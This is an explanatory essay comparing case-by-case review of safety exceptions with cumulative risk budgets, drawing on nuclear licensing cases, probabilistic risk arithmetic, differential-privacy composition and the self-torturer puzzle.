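# Cumulative Risk Budgets and Case-by-Case Review of Safety Exceptions

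## What a safety exception is and two ways to control exceptions

Organisations that run dangerous technology occasionally grant safety exceptions, which are recorded permissions to depart from a written safety requirement that otherwise stays in force. There are two main ways to control these exceptions. In case-by-case review, someone decides each request on its own merits, with no limit on how many can be approved. Under an allowance, or risk budget, each exception also uses up part of a fixed total, and once the total is used up, the next request is refused even if it looks harmless. The choice arises in nuclear power, spaceflight, navies and civil aviation, and now in the oversight of AI systems.

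A repair at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows what a request looks like. On 15 December 2016, a connecting rod broke during a routine test of one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators, which power the unit's safety equipment if the outside electricity supply fails. The unit's licence let the reactor run for ten days with one generator out of service before the operators had to shut it down. The repair would take longer, so the owner, Arizona Public Service, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for 21 days, and the staff agreed on 23 December. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, told the commissioners' assistants that the owner had promised to station three portable generators at the plant and postpone optional maintenance on the other generator and the power lines. Lewis added that the staff would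 judge any request for more time "on its own merits". The owner soon asked for more, and on 4 January 2017 the NRC extended the time to 62 days. The reactor ran for 57 days without the generator, according to Randazzo (2017), in *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup*.

### What counts as an exception

The underlying rule at Palo Verde required two working generators. A standing permission let the plant run with one for up to ten days (nuclear engineers call such a limit a completion time), and the owner obtained a second permission for a single repair. The second permission was in substance an exception rather than a rule change, even though the NRC gave it by amending the licence. The amendment covered only that repair to one generator, and the ten-day limit stayed in force for everything else.

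A violation is a departure without permission, and Palo Verde has had one of those too. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the NRC issued an inspection finding in February 2007. A generator at the same unit had been out of action for 18 days, longer than the licence allowed, while the reactor kept running. The plant was in much the same physical state as in 2016, with one generator working and one not, but in 2016 somebody had examined the departure beforehand and arranged for it.

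Once a rule changes to permit something, doing it no longer requires an exception. Palo Verde's original limit was 72 hours. In December 2006, Lochbaum notes, the NRC raised it to ten days for all three of the plant's reactors, and after that an eight-day repair needed no special permission. Anyone who counts exceptions has to watch for such changes, because an organisation can shorten its list by loosening its rules.

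Sometimes a requirement also does not apply to a system, such as a rule about crew seats for an uncrewed probe. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) requires a documented and peer-reviewed analysis before anyone can claim that a requirement does not apply. This precaution is sensible because such a claim would otherwise be an easy way to avoid a rule.

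Names for exceptions vary by field. At NASA, a deviation releases a project from a requirement before the project formally sets that requirement in its own controlled documents, and a waiver releases it afterwards. An exemption is usually a regulator's release from a regulation. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for plant owners, distinguishes exemptions from ordinary licence changes, which must still meet the regulations. A deferral postpones the date for meeting a requirement without changing the requirement itself. NASA no longer uses the term "exception". It processes even findings that a requirement does not apply as waiver or deviation requests, so a count of its waivers may include cases in which no one departed from a requirement.

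Even a well-run organisation may need safety exceptions. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), a rule in force until 21 December 2026, describes asking for relief as an "expected and accepted part" of setting proper requirements. People write requirements before they know every system and circumstance the requirements will apply to, and strict compliance is occasionally the worse choice.

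In July 2020, for example, the owner of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia wanted to overhaul diesel generators more than 40 years old, under a limit of 14 days per outage. Gayheart (2020), in *License Amendment Request to Revise the Required Actions of Technical Specifications 3.8.1*, estimated that the planned work would take 12 days and 4 hours, or 18 days and 16 hours if the engineers found a damaged part or the pandemic sent technicians into quarantine. One of the generators served both of the plant's reactors, and its late return would have forced both to shut down. Gayheart therefore asked in advance for 19 days, once per generator and only for this overhaul. Refusing such a request also carries risk, because a shutdown disturbs a reactor while it is short of a generator, and an owner who could never get permission would be tempted to hurry the overhaul or postpone it. But owners also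 lose income when a reactor stops, which is a good reason to let somebody else judge the request.

### Case-by-case review

In case-by-case review, reviewers decide each exception on its own merits, with no limit on the total they grant. The Palo Verde staff worked this way. They considered why the owner needed the time, the remaining power sources, the safety margins and the substitute measures, and they decided twice, once for 21 days and once for 62.

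Case-by-case review depends on reviewers who know the system well enough to see what a request leaves out and who are free to refuse a colleague with a deadline. NASA's procedures address both points. A request must state the departure, the reasons for it, the resulting change in risk, the alternative precautions, and when the project will comply, if ever. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk must formally agree to it. A safety official decides whether the request is within policy, and a manager senior to the requester then accepts the added risk. The safety official's signature does not count as acceptance. If someone files a dissent against a local office's decision, it goes to the agency's chief of safety. In urgent cases, senior officials on site may sign a waiver, but only for the immediate operation and for a stated time.

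Independent and competent judges may still disagree. NRC experts differed strongly over whether Palo Verde should keep running, as Randazzo reported from leaked documents. Lochbaum argues that the approval contradicted the agency's other decisions. In 2015 the owner of the DC Cook plant in Michigan asked for 65 days to repair a wrecked generator. The NRC asked how the reactor would cope if a cooling pipe broke, outside power failed and the remaining generator failed, and the owner shut the reactor down. Lochbaum also finds it senseless that the NRC issued a finding against Palo Verde in 2007 for 18 days without a generator but accepted 62 days ten years later. This comparison is weaker because the earlier fault was hidden, so presumably nobody had brought in portable generators to cover for it. The DC Cook comparison is harder to answer, and it points to a weakness of the method, which is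 that reviewers who take each case afresh can treat like cases differently, with no running total to reveal the inconsistency.

### The allowance

An allowance is a fixed limit on the total number of exceptions, or on the total risk they add, within a stated scope and period. In 1986 Southern California Edison proposed one for the same kind of outage as at Palo Verde. Its San Onofre plant then had a limit of 72 hours for each diesel generator outage, which Medford (1986) noted in *Application for amends to Licenses NPF-10 & NPF-15* permitted an "unlimited number of 72 hour outages". The company offered to cap the combined outage time of a reactor's two generators at 800 hours in any 365 consecutive days. In return, it asked that a single outage be allowed to last up to seven days.

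An exception's charge is the amount of risk it uses up, and here hours stand in for risk. If Palo Verde had worked under San Onofre's allowance, a ten-day repair would have used 240 hours. The extension to 21 days would have raised the charge to 504 hours, leaving 296 for both generators for the rest of the year. The 62 days come to 1,488 hours, nearly twice the whole allowance, and the portable generators would not have changed that total.

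To work, an allowance needs a scope, which settles whose exceptions count against it. At San Onofre these were the outages of two generators on one reactor, and only while the reactor was running or still hot. The allowance also needs a unit, such as hours, and a window, the period over which charges add up before the allowance is renewed. It needs a register of all exceptions in force, with their charges, owners and expiry dates, because without one nobody knows how much is left. The file of approved and rejected requests that each NASA centre keeps is a start, but it does not by itself show what is in force today. Finally, somebody must be able to refuse. The San Onofre proposal was weak here because past 800 hours the company would have had to notify the NRC but not to shut down, which made the figure closer to an alarm than to a limit. Medford reasoned that exceeding 800 hours was not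 unsafe in itself and that each case deserved its own evaluation.

The company based the number on how much outage time it expected the plant to need, not on how dangerous that time would be. It assumed that each generator would be started 50 times a year and fail once in every 20 starts, which gives 2.5 failures, and it allowed three days to repair each failure. It added 16 days a year for maintenance, doubled the result for two generators, and counted only the 70 per cent of the year in which it expected the reactor to be operating, for a total of about 800 hours. Managers could use this figure to tell whether their generators were doing worse than planned, but not to judge how much outage time was tolerable.

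### Measuring the charge in risk

Hours are easy to track but a crude measure of risk, since an hour without a generator counts the same whether one other source of power remains or five. Nuclear engineers can instead count the added risk itself against a budget. They estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of parts and people to estimate how often an accident will happen. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts choose the outcome they want to prevent and list the events that could start it, with a frequency for each. They work out which further failures would have to follow, multiply each starting event's frequency by the probabilities of those failures, and add the results for all the sequences that end in that outcome. For a reactor, the usual result is the core damage frequency, the estimated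 number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the nuclear fuel.

This example uses invented numbers and a single sequence of failures. Outside power fails once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. Each of two generators fails to start one time in 20. If neither starts, only a last backup, which fails one time in ten, can prevent core damage.

- Both generators in service: 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005 a year, or once in 200,000 years.
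- One generator out of service: 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

The outage makes core damage 20 times as frequent for as long as it lasts. The first figure is the baseline for measuring added risk, and the difference between the two is 0.000095 a year. Multiplying that difference by the length of the outage gives the added probability of core damage, which is the charge. For the 11 extra days, from 10 to 21, the charge is 0.000095 × 11/365, or about 2.9 in a million. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, likens running totals of such charges to tanks that fill up over time, and points out that somebody has to decide when to reset them to zero.

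Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 assumes that the generators fail independently. If a shared flaw such as bad fuel disables both in one attempt out of 200, the baseline triples. Analysts call such a flaw a common cause and look for it with particular care. The NRC's inspection report *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017) gives an NRC analyst's estimate that the real breakdown at Palo Verde added 3.7 in a million to the probability of core damage. This estimate is for the breakdown, not the extension. It assumes that there was a common cause and that the generator had already been unable to work for 30 days, but the owner later checked the station's other five diesel engines and found no shared fault. Credit for the portable generators would have lowered the estimate further. The NRC cautions against reducing such an assessment to one number and presents each frequency as a range.

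### The case for review, and for combining the two

These difficulties are a large part of the case for review, because a reviewer needs no common unit. The owner of Palo Verde did not base its first request on a risk calculation, but the staff could still weigh it on engineering grounds and use the risk figures as a supplement. A reviewer can also consider details that a count of hours leaves out, such as how many portable generators are on site. Review also avoids creating a sense of entitlement. Under an allowance, a manager with 300 hours left in December may come to regard them as the plant's property and go ahead with an outage that nobody would have defended on its merits, because the hours are available. Medford expected the opposite, that a yearly cap would encourage the plant to schedule its maintenance well and keep the generators available. Both effects are plausible, and the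 application offers no data on either.

An organisation can, however, judge each request on its merits and also keep a fixed total, so that a request needs both a good reason and room in the total. Most real allowances work this way. The NRC's *Item B-56* describes such a scheme, which the agency's staff proposed in 1982. A plant could exceed 72 hours in a single outage when the repair made it necessary, but its cumulative outage time would have a yearly limit, based on the reliability of its worst generator in service. The NRC eventually settled the issue through other guidance. The NRC guide of 2018 also expects those who decide on licence changes to track and consider their cumulative effect. This is weaker than a fixed total, because a reviewer can consider the cumulative effect and still approve the change.

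## Why exceptions that pass one by one can be unsafe together

The case for a fixed total rests on a short argument:

1. Each exception adds less risk than some limit.
2. Nothing limits how many exceptions can be in force.
3. The added risks accumulate.
4. Therefore nothing limits the total added risk.

If the argument is sound, case-by-case review allows the total risk to become dangerous, because careful decisions on single requests cannot by themselves keep it low. An organisation that grants three exceptions a year may still never come near a dangerous total. The phrase "nothing limits" is also slightly loose, since the probability of an accident cannot exceed 1.

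The first premise holds wherever reviewers apply a threshold and estimate the risk correctly. The NRC's 2018 guide sets such a threshold. The staff will consider a licence change that raises a reactor's core damage frequency by less than one in a million a year, whether or not anyone has calculated the plant's total. For an increase of between one and ten in a million, the owner must show that the total is below 100 in a million. The staff would not normally consider a larger increase. These figures are indicative. If a plant's total looks considerably higher than 100 in a million, the NRC wants the owner to look for reductions, however small the proposed increase.

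A threshold also gives people a reason to split their requests. A risk increase of five in a million can be submitted as six requests of about 0.83 in a million each. The NRC lets owners combine related changes in one request and expects them to assess the changes both individually and together. This covers only changes submitted together, so the combined effect of separate requests has to be caught by tracking earlier changes.

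The second premise is never quite true, because reviewers have limited time, there are only so many rules to depart from, and exceptions expire. If managers grant ten exceptions a month and each lasts three months, about 30 will be in force at any time. But nobody chose that number with safety in mind, and it rises whenever the organisation gets busier or speeds up its approvals.

The argument also has a small gap. If the first exception added a risk of half of one in a million, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the total would stay below one in a million however many exceptions were approved. The argument works only if the added risks do not keep shrinking in this way, which is reasonable to assume because case-by-case review does not require later exceptions to be smaller than earlier ones.

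The third premise is the main problem. Added risks accumulate, but their total can equal, far exceed or fall below the sum of the amounts deducted from the risk budget for each exception, depending on how the exceptions are connected.

### Separate risks

Suppose a plant has 40 exceptions in force. Each raises the core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million per year through a different sequence of failures, so each one passes a threshold of one in a million. Together they add 36 in a million, more than three times the largest increase that the NRC would normally consider in a single request. If the plant started at 70 in a million, it is now at 106 in a million.

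Adding the risks is correct here because the total accident frequency is the sum of the frequencies of separate accident sequences. The NRC likewise says that analysts can add the average risks of hazards such as fires and floods because the hazards are independent. It also warns that analysts tend to treat the less important contributions more cautiously than the important ones. Forty cautious estimates could therefore produce an inflated total, so a safety office that adds them should know which estimates are realistic and which are deliberately pessimistic.

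An extra risk of 36 in a million a year amounts to one additional accident in about 28,000 years of operation, or roughly one chance in 900 over 30 years. Whether that is too much can't be decided by arithmetic alone. But because the fortieth request looks the same as the first, reviewers get no warning as the total grows.

### Exceptions that weaken the same defence

Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and an accident. Each fails one time in 100, independently of the others, so all three fail together one time in a million. When someone asks to waive one barrier, a reviewer calculates the added risk assuming the other two are in place. The table shows what happens when reviewers grant one, two or three such requests and assess each one this way. All figures are chances in a million per fault.

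| Barriers waived | Chance of an accident | True added risk | Sum of the separate charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Two | 10,000 | 9,999 | 198 |
| Three | 1,000,000 (certain) | 999,999 | 297 |

With two barriers waived, the true added risk is about 50 times the sum of the charges. With all three waived, every fault causes an accident, but the charges add up to less than one in 3,000.

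Adding the risks of separate waivers understates their combined risk by a larger factor when the barriers are more reliable, because a reliable barrier makes waiving another one look safe. If three independent barriers each fail with probability *p*, waiving one adds *p*² − *p*³ to the probability of an accident, and waiving two adds *p* − *p*³. The combined increase is (1 + *p*)/(2*p*) times the sum of the two separate increases. That is about 50 times when each barrier fails one time in 100, and about 500 times when each fails one time in 1,000.

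These figures leave out any common cause, such as a flaw shared by several AI agents that run on the same model.

A rule of probability called the union bound may seem to offer protection. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The rule does not assume independence, so people often use it to add up risks they do not fully understand. In the table, the sum of the charges is far too low, whereas it would be a safe overestimate if the rule applied to them.

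The rule is true, but the charges describe the wrong events. Call the barriers A, B and C. If the reviewer waives only A, an accident happens when B and C both fail. If the reviewer waives only B, it happens when A and C both fail. The union bound correctly limits the chance that at least one of those pairs fails to about 200 in a million. But with A and B both waived, an accident needs only C to fail. About 9,800 times in a million, C fails when A and B would both have worked. Neither charge includes those cases, because each was calculated with the other barrier in place. This problem does not arise for the 40 separate exceptions, since none of them changes the risk of another.

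A risk budget that adds up such figures fails too. If the limit were 300 in a million, the budget would allow all three waivers, since at 99 each they total 297, and nothing would be left to stop an accident.

The remedy is to measure the risk each exception adds when the earlier ones are already in force. The second waiver then adds 9,900 in a million, and the two increases sum to the true total of 9,999, provided that total is measured from the risk before the first waiver. If two teams ask for equivalent waivers, the second to ask therefore uses 100 times as much of the risk budget. This accurately reflects the risk the second waiver adds, though some managers will think it unfair.

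### Exceptions that overlap

The sum of the charges can also overstate the added risk. Suppose barrier A consists of an alarm and a guard who answers it. One exception switches off the alarm and another sends the guard home. Either is enough to disable the barrier, so each has a charge of 99 in a million. Together they still disable only that barrier, so the true added risk is 99 in a million, although the charges add up to 198.

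This error is on the safe side, but an allowance would rule out some exceptions that add no risk, and managers who notice this will take the accounts less seriously. The second exception also adds no risk only while the first lasts. If somebody switches the alarm back on, the guard's absence becomes the only reason the barrier is down, and the second exception's charge should rise from zero to 99.

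Nuclear analysts face a similar problem when they rank equipment by its importance to safety, often to relax the rules for less important items. The NRC warns that when importance is calculated one item at a time, every item in a group can be rated unimportant even though the group as a whole matters a great deal. Owners therefore have to account for the effect of changing all the low-ranked items at once. The NRC says there is no widely accepted measure of a group's importance, and it relies on the owner's qualitative judgement where analysts lack a suitable one.

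### Differential privacy

In differential privacy, researchers have proved when risks counted against a budget add up. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. The publisher adds random noise to each answer, so that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology corporations and the US Census Bureau have deployed the method successfully.

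*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example of data releases that seem harmless separately but together reveal private information. An employer who pays for health insurance may see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts work, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

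With noise in each answer, the combined exposure has a limit, which researchers call basic composition: the ε of several independent answers together is at most the sum of their separate ε. The proof takes one step. The probability of getting a particular set of independent answers is the product of their probabilities. One person's data can change each of these by a factor of at most e^ε, so the factors multiply and the exponents add:

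e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

A query with an ε of 0.1 can change a probability by about 11 per cent, which is hardly noticeable. Forty such queries have a combined ε of 4 and can change a probability by a factor of about 55.

Steinke also shows that nobody can improve on this sum in the worst case, with an example in which the combined exposure reaches it. But in that example the noise in every single answer has to fall in the same direction. For 40 answers the chance of this is about one in a trillion. If the publisher accepts a very small probability δ that the promise fails, a better limit becomes available. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved it in 2010 under the name of advanced composition, and *On Avoiding the Union Bound When Answering Multiple Differentially Private Queries* (2020) gives the formula, which for *k* queries is:

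ε_total = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of queries. For 1,000 queries with an ε of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, basic composition gives a total of 10 and advanced composition gives about 1.8. For 4,000 queries, the totals are 40 and about 3.7, so quadrupling the queries roughly doubles the total under advanced composition. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) points out that the advanced composition theorem is not exact and applies only when all queries have the same privacy settings.

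Safety offices can borrow the idea of a budget from differential privacy but not its theorems. A query's ε is a worst-case limit that holds whatever other answers an attacker has seen, so the query uses the same amount of the budget when others are added. The risk from waiving a barrier, however, depends on which other barriers are in place. The square-root rule transfers even less well, because it relies on random noise that sometimes points towards the truth about a person and sometimes away from it, so the leaks partly cancel. Accident risks add up without cancelling, so forty separate exceptions at 0.9 in a million each come to the full 36 in a million.

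The need to choose does carry over. Steinke compares the privacy budget to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A part that gets more of the budget gives more accurate results but leaves less for the others, so somebody has to judge which parts matter most. Case-by-case review doesn't require that judgement, because one approval takes nothing away from the next applicant.

### The self-torturer

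Philosophers have studied the same pattern in the choices of a single person. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly return it all to be free of the pain.

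Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. An allowance is a plan of this kind. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only what goes wrong for someone who has a plan. A man who drifts to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no resolution, but he has still behaved irrationally. White would judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, even if he didn't adopt them. By that standard, an organisation cannot excuse a very high total by pointing out that it never set a limit.

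Others deny that every step is a good bargain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy ask what would happen if the man described his pain many times at each setting. From one setting to the next, the share of times he called it "moderately painful" might rise from 3.7 to 4 per cent. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if he cannot feel the difference on a given day, and at some point the extra pain will not be worth $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss this reply at length in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, but this cannot be true of every grain. In the same way, some turn of the dial is a bad trade, although it is vague which one.

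These replies suggest a serious objection to the accumulation argument. If the 40 exceptions are separate and each brings a benefit greater than its risk, then their combined benefit exceeds their combined risk, and there is no reason to regret approving them. If instead a total risk of 36 in a million is too high for what the 40 exceptions achieve, then 0.9 in a million was too high for what the average one achieves. In that case the reviewers mistakenly approved exceptions that weren't worth their risk, and better review would have prevented this without any allowance.

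The objection holds when reviewers compare the benefit of each request with its risk. It does not hold when they approve anything below a risk threshold, because they never make that comparison. It also fails when exceptions interact, since the first waiver of a barrier may be well worth its risk while the second adds far more risk than it is worth. The objection also depends on the same people receiving the benefit and bearing the risk. People who live near a reactor may reasonably want a ceiling on their total risk, even if every exception saves the owner more money than the calculated cost of the added danger.

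Tenenbaum and Raffman would resist the objection even for separate risks. They consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice is identical, so standard decision theory seems to allow only two consistent policies: always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and stop. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is, and that a person may therefore turn down a step that would be worth taking on its own. Elson thinks the standard theory can handle the self-torturer case without this revision. The dispute affects how an organisation should explain a refusal. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, it can tell a manager that the request was acceptable in itself but was refused because of the total risk. On the standard view, it has to show that the risk of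 this particular exception outweighed its benefit.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. Each week he forgets the earlier steps, believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends in agony, yet each decision seems reasonable given what he knows. Reviewers without a register of past exceptions are in much the same position, although their organisation could have kept one.

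### The reviewer who considers the whole system

An experienced reviewer might object that competent people know the plant, remember last month's waivers, and would never treat a barrier as intact when a colleague had just removed it.

The NRC's guide largely supports this answer. The risk model behind a request should reflect the plant's earlier changes. The owner should list any submitted changes not yet in the model, with each one's calculated risk, the equipment it affects and any measures that compensate for it. When an owner combines several changes and any of them increases risk, the package should not create significant new combinations of failures. The owner also may not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from rare ones. A reviewer with a complete model of the three barriers would see that the second waiver adds 9,900 in a million to the risk and would refuse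 it. For interactions in the model, this kind of review is better than an allowance that assigns each exception a fixed risk, because that allowance would let the waiver through.

Forty exceptions form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A computer can check all of them, but it will find only the connections that somebody has put into the model. The NRC concedes that qualitative effects and the combined effects of several changes are sometimes difficult to model. Timing can also cause errors. Two reviewers who handle different requests in the same week may each assume that the barrier affected by the other's request is still in place, which stops being true once they approve the requests.

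Separate risks present a different problem, which remains even when a reviewer knows everything about the plant. Suppose the total risk at the plant with 40 exceptions is 36 in a million, and the next request has a good reason behind it and would add 0.9. The request is no worse than the 40 that colleagues have approved, so the only reason to refuse it is that the total is already high enough. A reviewer who refuses for that reason is applying an allowance, and colleagues can apply the same one only if somebody has written the figure down.

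## The baseline against which each exception is judged

A limit on added risk needs a baseline. If an organisation lets each request increase risk by up to 10 per cent, the baseline determines how strict that limit is.

Reviewers can compare each request with the original design and ignore all other exceptions. They can instead compare it with the latest approved state, which includes the exceptions already in force. Or they can assess all open exceptions together, including the new one, against the original design.

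Suppose the original risk is 1, the exceptions add separate risks, and each uses its full 10 per cent. Under the first method, each request adds 0.1, so ten requests bring the risk to 2.0. Under the second, each request multiplies the risk by 1.1, so ten bring it to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. Under the third, the risk cannot exceed 1.1, however many requests there are.

| Requests granted | Original design, others ignored | Latest approved state | Original design, all counted together |
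|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.59 | at most 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.73 | at most 1.1 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 45.3 | at most 1.1 |

The first column is the misleading one, because a manager could truthfully report that no exception added more than 10 per cent to the risk of the original design even though the total risk had doubled. Judging each exception against an unchanged baseline does not limit the total unless somebody adds up the exceptions. If the exceptions weaken the same defence, the true figure can be far higher than 2.0.

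The second method catches this because it measures each exception with the earlier ones in force. However, it recalculates the 10 per cent limit on a risk that has already grown. If the limit per request were a fixed amount, say 0.1, ten exceptions would bring the risk to 2.0 rather than 2.59. An organisation can therefore measure the risk each exception adds to the current state, as with the three barriers, but compare the total added risk with a limit fixed at the outset.

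Other baselines are possible. Limits on equipment outages at nuclear plants can use a plant with nothing out for maintenance as the baseline. An AI developer can compare its model with its rivals' models, but that baseline moves whenever a rival relaxes its safeguards.

### Changes that a nuclear plant may make without asking

US nuclear rules mostly use the latest state of the plant as the baseline. The clearest case is 10 CFR 50.59, which since 1962 has let owners make certain changes to a plant or its procedures without the NRC's prior approval. These changes depart from the plant's safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and shows that it can withstand a set of accidents. They are not strictly exceptions, because the owner must still meet the regulations, but they raise the same problem because they can add risk in small steps.

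Under the old wording, risk could hardly accumulate. An owner needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", so changes made without approval should have added no risk, even together. Read strictly, this meant owners had to send many trivial changes to the regulator. The commissioners told their staff to allow "minimal" increases, which a staff paper by the NRC (1999) defines as greater than negligible. The final rule, published in the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), requires approval only for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction or the resulting radiation dose. It also keeps several other tests, such as whether the change makes a new type of accident possible.

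Owners judge each change against the current safety report, including revisions they have not yet sent to the NRC. The NRC wanted decisions to rest on the most complete and accurate information. Using the updated report helps an engineer notice that last year's change affects this year's, but it also makes every accepted increase in risk part of the starting point for the next one.

The rule does not set a number for a minimal increase in accident frequency, but the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, does. Under the final draft of its guidance (NEI, 2000), an increase is acceptable if it is calculated to be no more than 10 per cent of the frequency before the change, or if it leaves the frequency below one in a million a year or a threshold specific to the plant. NEI issued the guidance later that year. The NRC endorses it, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive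 Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025). The 10 per cent test is the one in the second column of the table, applied to one accident at a time.

NEI sets the threshold for equipment malfunctions at a doubling of the likelihood. Ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024, though the changes would probably fail another test first, since a change that reduces redundancy or takes stresses beyond code limits needs approval whatever the calculation shows. Accidents have a looser outer limit. Engineers sort them into classes, such as those not expected during the life of the plant, and a change that moves an accident into a more frequent class needs approval. The classes are wide, however. Forty-nine increases of 10 per cent would turn an accident expected once in 10,000 years into one expected about once in 94 years, which would stay in the same class because it would still not be expected during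 a plant's 40-year licence.

The NRC treated radiation doses differently. In 1998 it asked for comments on three definitions of a minimal increase: a fixed 0.5 rem (a unit of dose), a percentage that falls in steps as the dose nears the limit, and 10 per cent of the remaining margin. Most commenters preferred the last, and the NRC adopted it. Suppose the calculated dose to the thyroid at the edge of the site is 25 rem and the limit is 300. The margin is 275, so one change may add 27.5 rem and bring the dose to 52.5. The next may add only 24.75. After ten such changes the dose is about 204 rem, after twenty it is about 267, and it never reaches 300. For some accidents, a lower guideline value stops the increases sooner.

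The accumulation argument does not apply here because the steps shrink. A moving baseline can therefore be safe if a fixed ceiling determines the size of each step, although ten full steps still use up 65 per cent of the original margin. The steps do not shrink at plants whose doses already exceed the guideline value. A change at such a plant may add 0.1 rem, which the NRC regards as within the error of the calculation, and under NEI's wording of the test, the next change starts from the new figure.

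### What the NRC decided about accumulation

When the NRC (1998) proposed the new test, it wrote that it was "concerned about the cumulative effect of minimal increases". It proposed that each update of the safety report describe the net effect of all changes since the previous update, including the effects on probabilities, calculated doses and equipment performance.

Many commenters called this burdensome and, given how small the increases would be, unnecessary. Some pointed out that they would have to quantify increases that engineers had judged only qualitatively. The NRC agreed that its adopted criteria and the existing duty to update the report made the extra burden unwarranted, and it dropped the proposal. Owners still have to show the effects of their changes in the updated report and send a summary of them at least every 24 months.

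This reasoning is fairly strong for doses, since the steps shrink and the updated report gives the current figure. It is weaker for accident frequencies, because those steps do not shrink, and when an engineer judges an increase to be minimal without calculating it, there is no figure to add to a total. Even the abandoned proposal would have covered only the changes since the last update, so the NRC would have had to combine a series of reports to find the total since the plant was licensed.

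In 2026 the NRC proposed a second way to pass the test. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an owner use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change does not increase accident frequency or equipment malfunctions more than minimally. The model would have to cover the change fully and have been accepted by the NRC in an earlier application, and the change would have to preserve safety margins and layers of defence. This route would be optional, and the existing test would remain. The NRC explains it as a test of one change at a time, but it would weaken one of the 1999 objections, because changes that pass this way would come with figures that somebody could add up.

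### Changes that need approval

For changes that the NRC has to approve, section C.6.3.2 of its 2018 Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers cumulative risk. It includes the advice, described earlier, on modelling past changes and listing those not yet in the model. The NRC says that such a record helps to show that the owner is not using risk models "just" to "systematically increase risk". Owners may also list past changes that made the plant safer. If a request comes close to the guide's numerical limits, the owner should describe the combined effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk.

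This procedure accurately describes the plant's latest state, but it does not keep a running total of changes in risk since the original design. Once the model includes a past change, that change leaves the list and becomes part of the base risk. The list also covers only changes submitted for approval, so changes that owners make on their own authority enter the calculation only when someone updates the model. The guide's limit on a plant's total risk, which applies to all but the smallest increases, is a partial safeguard because it does not depend on a baseline.

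The NRC does accept that small effects can add up within a single change. Its guide lists seven considerations for judging defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection. NEI asked whether small effects on several of these considerations could together be significant. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the staff agreed that they could and rewrote the guide so that owners also consider all seven together. The same reasoning applies to small changes made in different years.

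### Why drift goes unnoticed

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from a smaller stock, so the standard can fall even when everyone is careful and honest. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly thought scientists should treat such recollections as data. His short essay relies on anecdotes and does not measure the effect, but a similar shift could occur at a reactor that runs for decades, since it outlasts the careers of most of its engineers. A newcomer who reads an updated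 safety report learns the plant's current state and has to look in the archive for the original.

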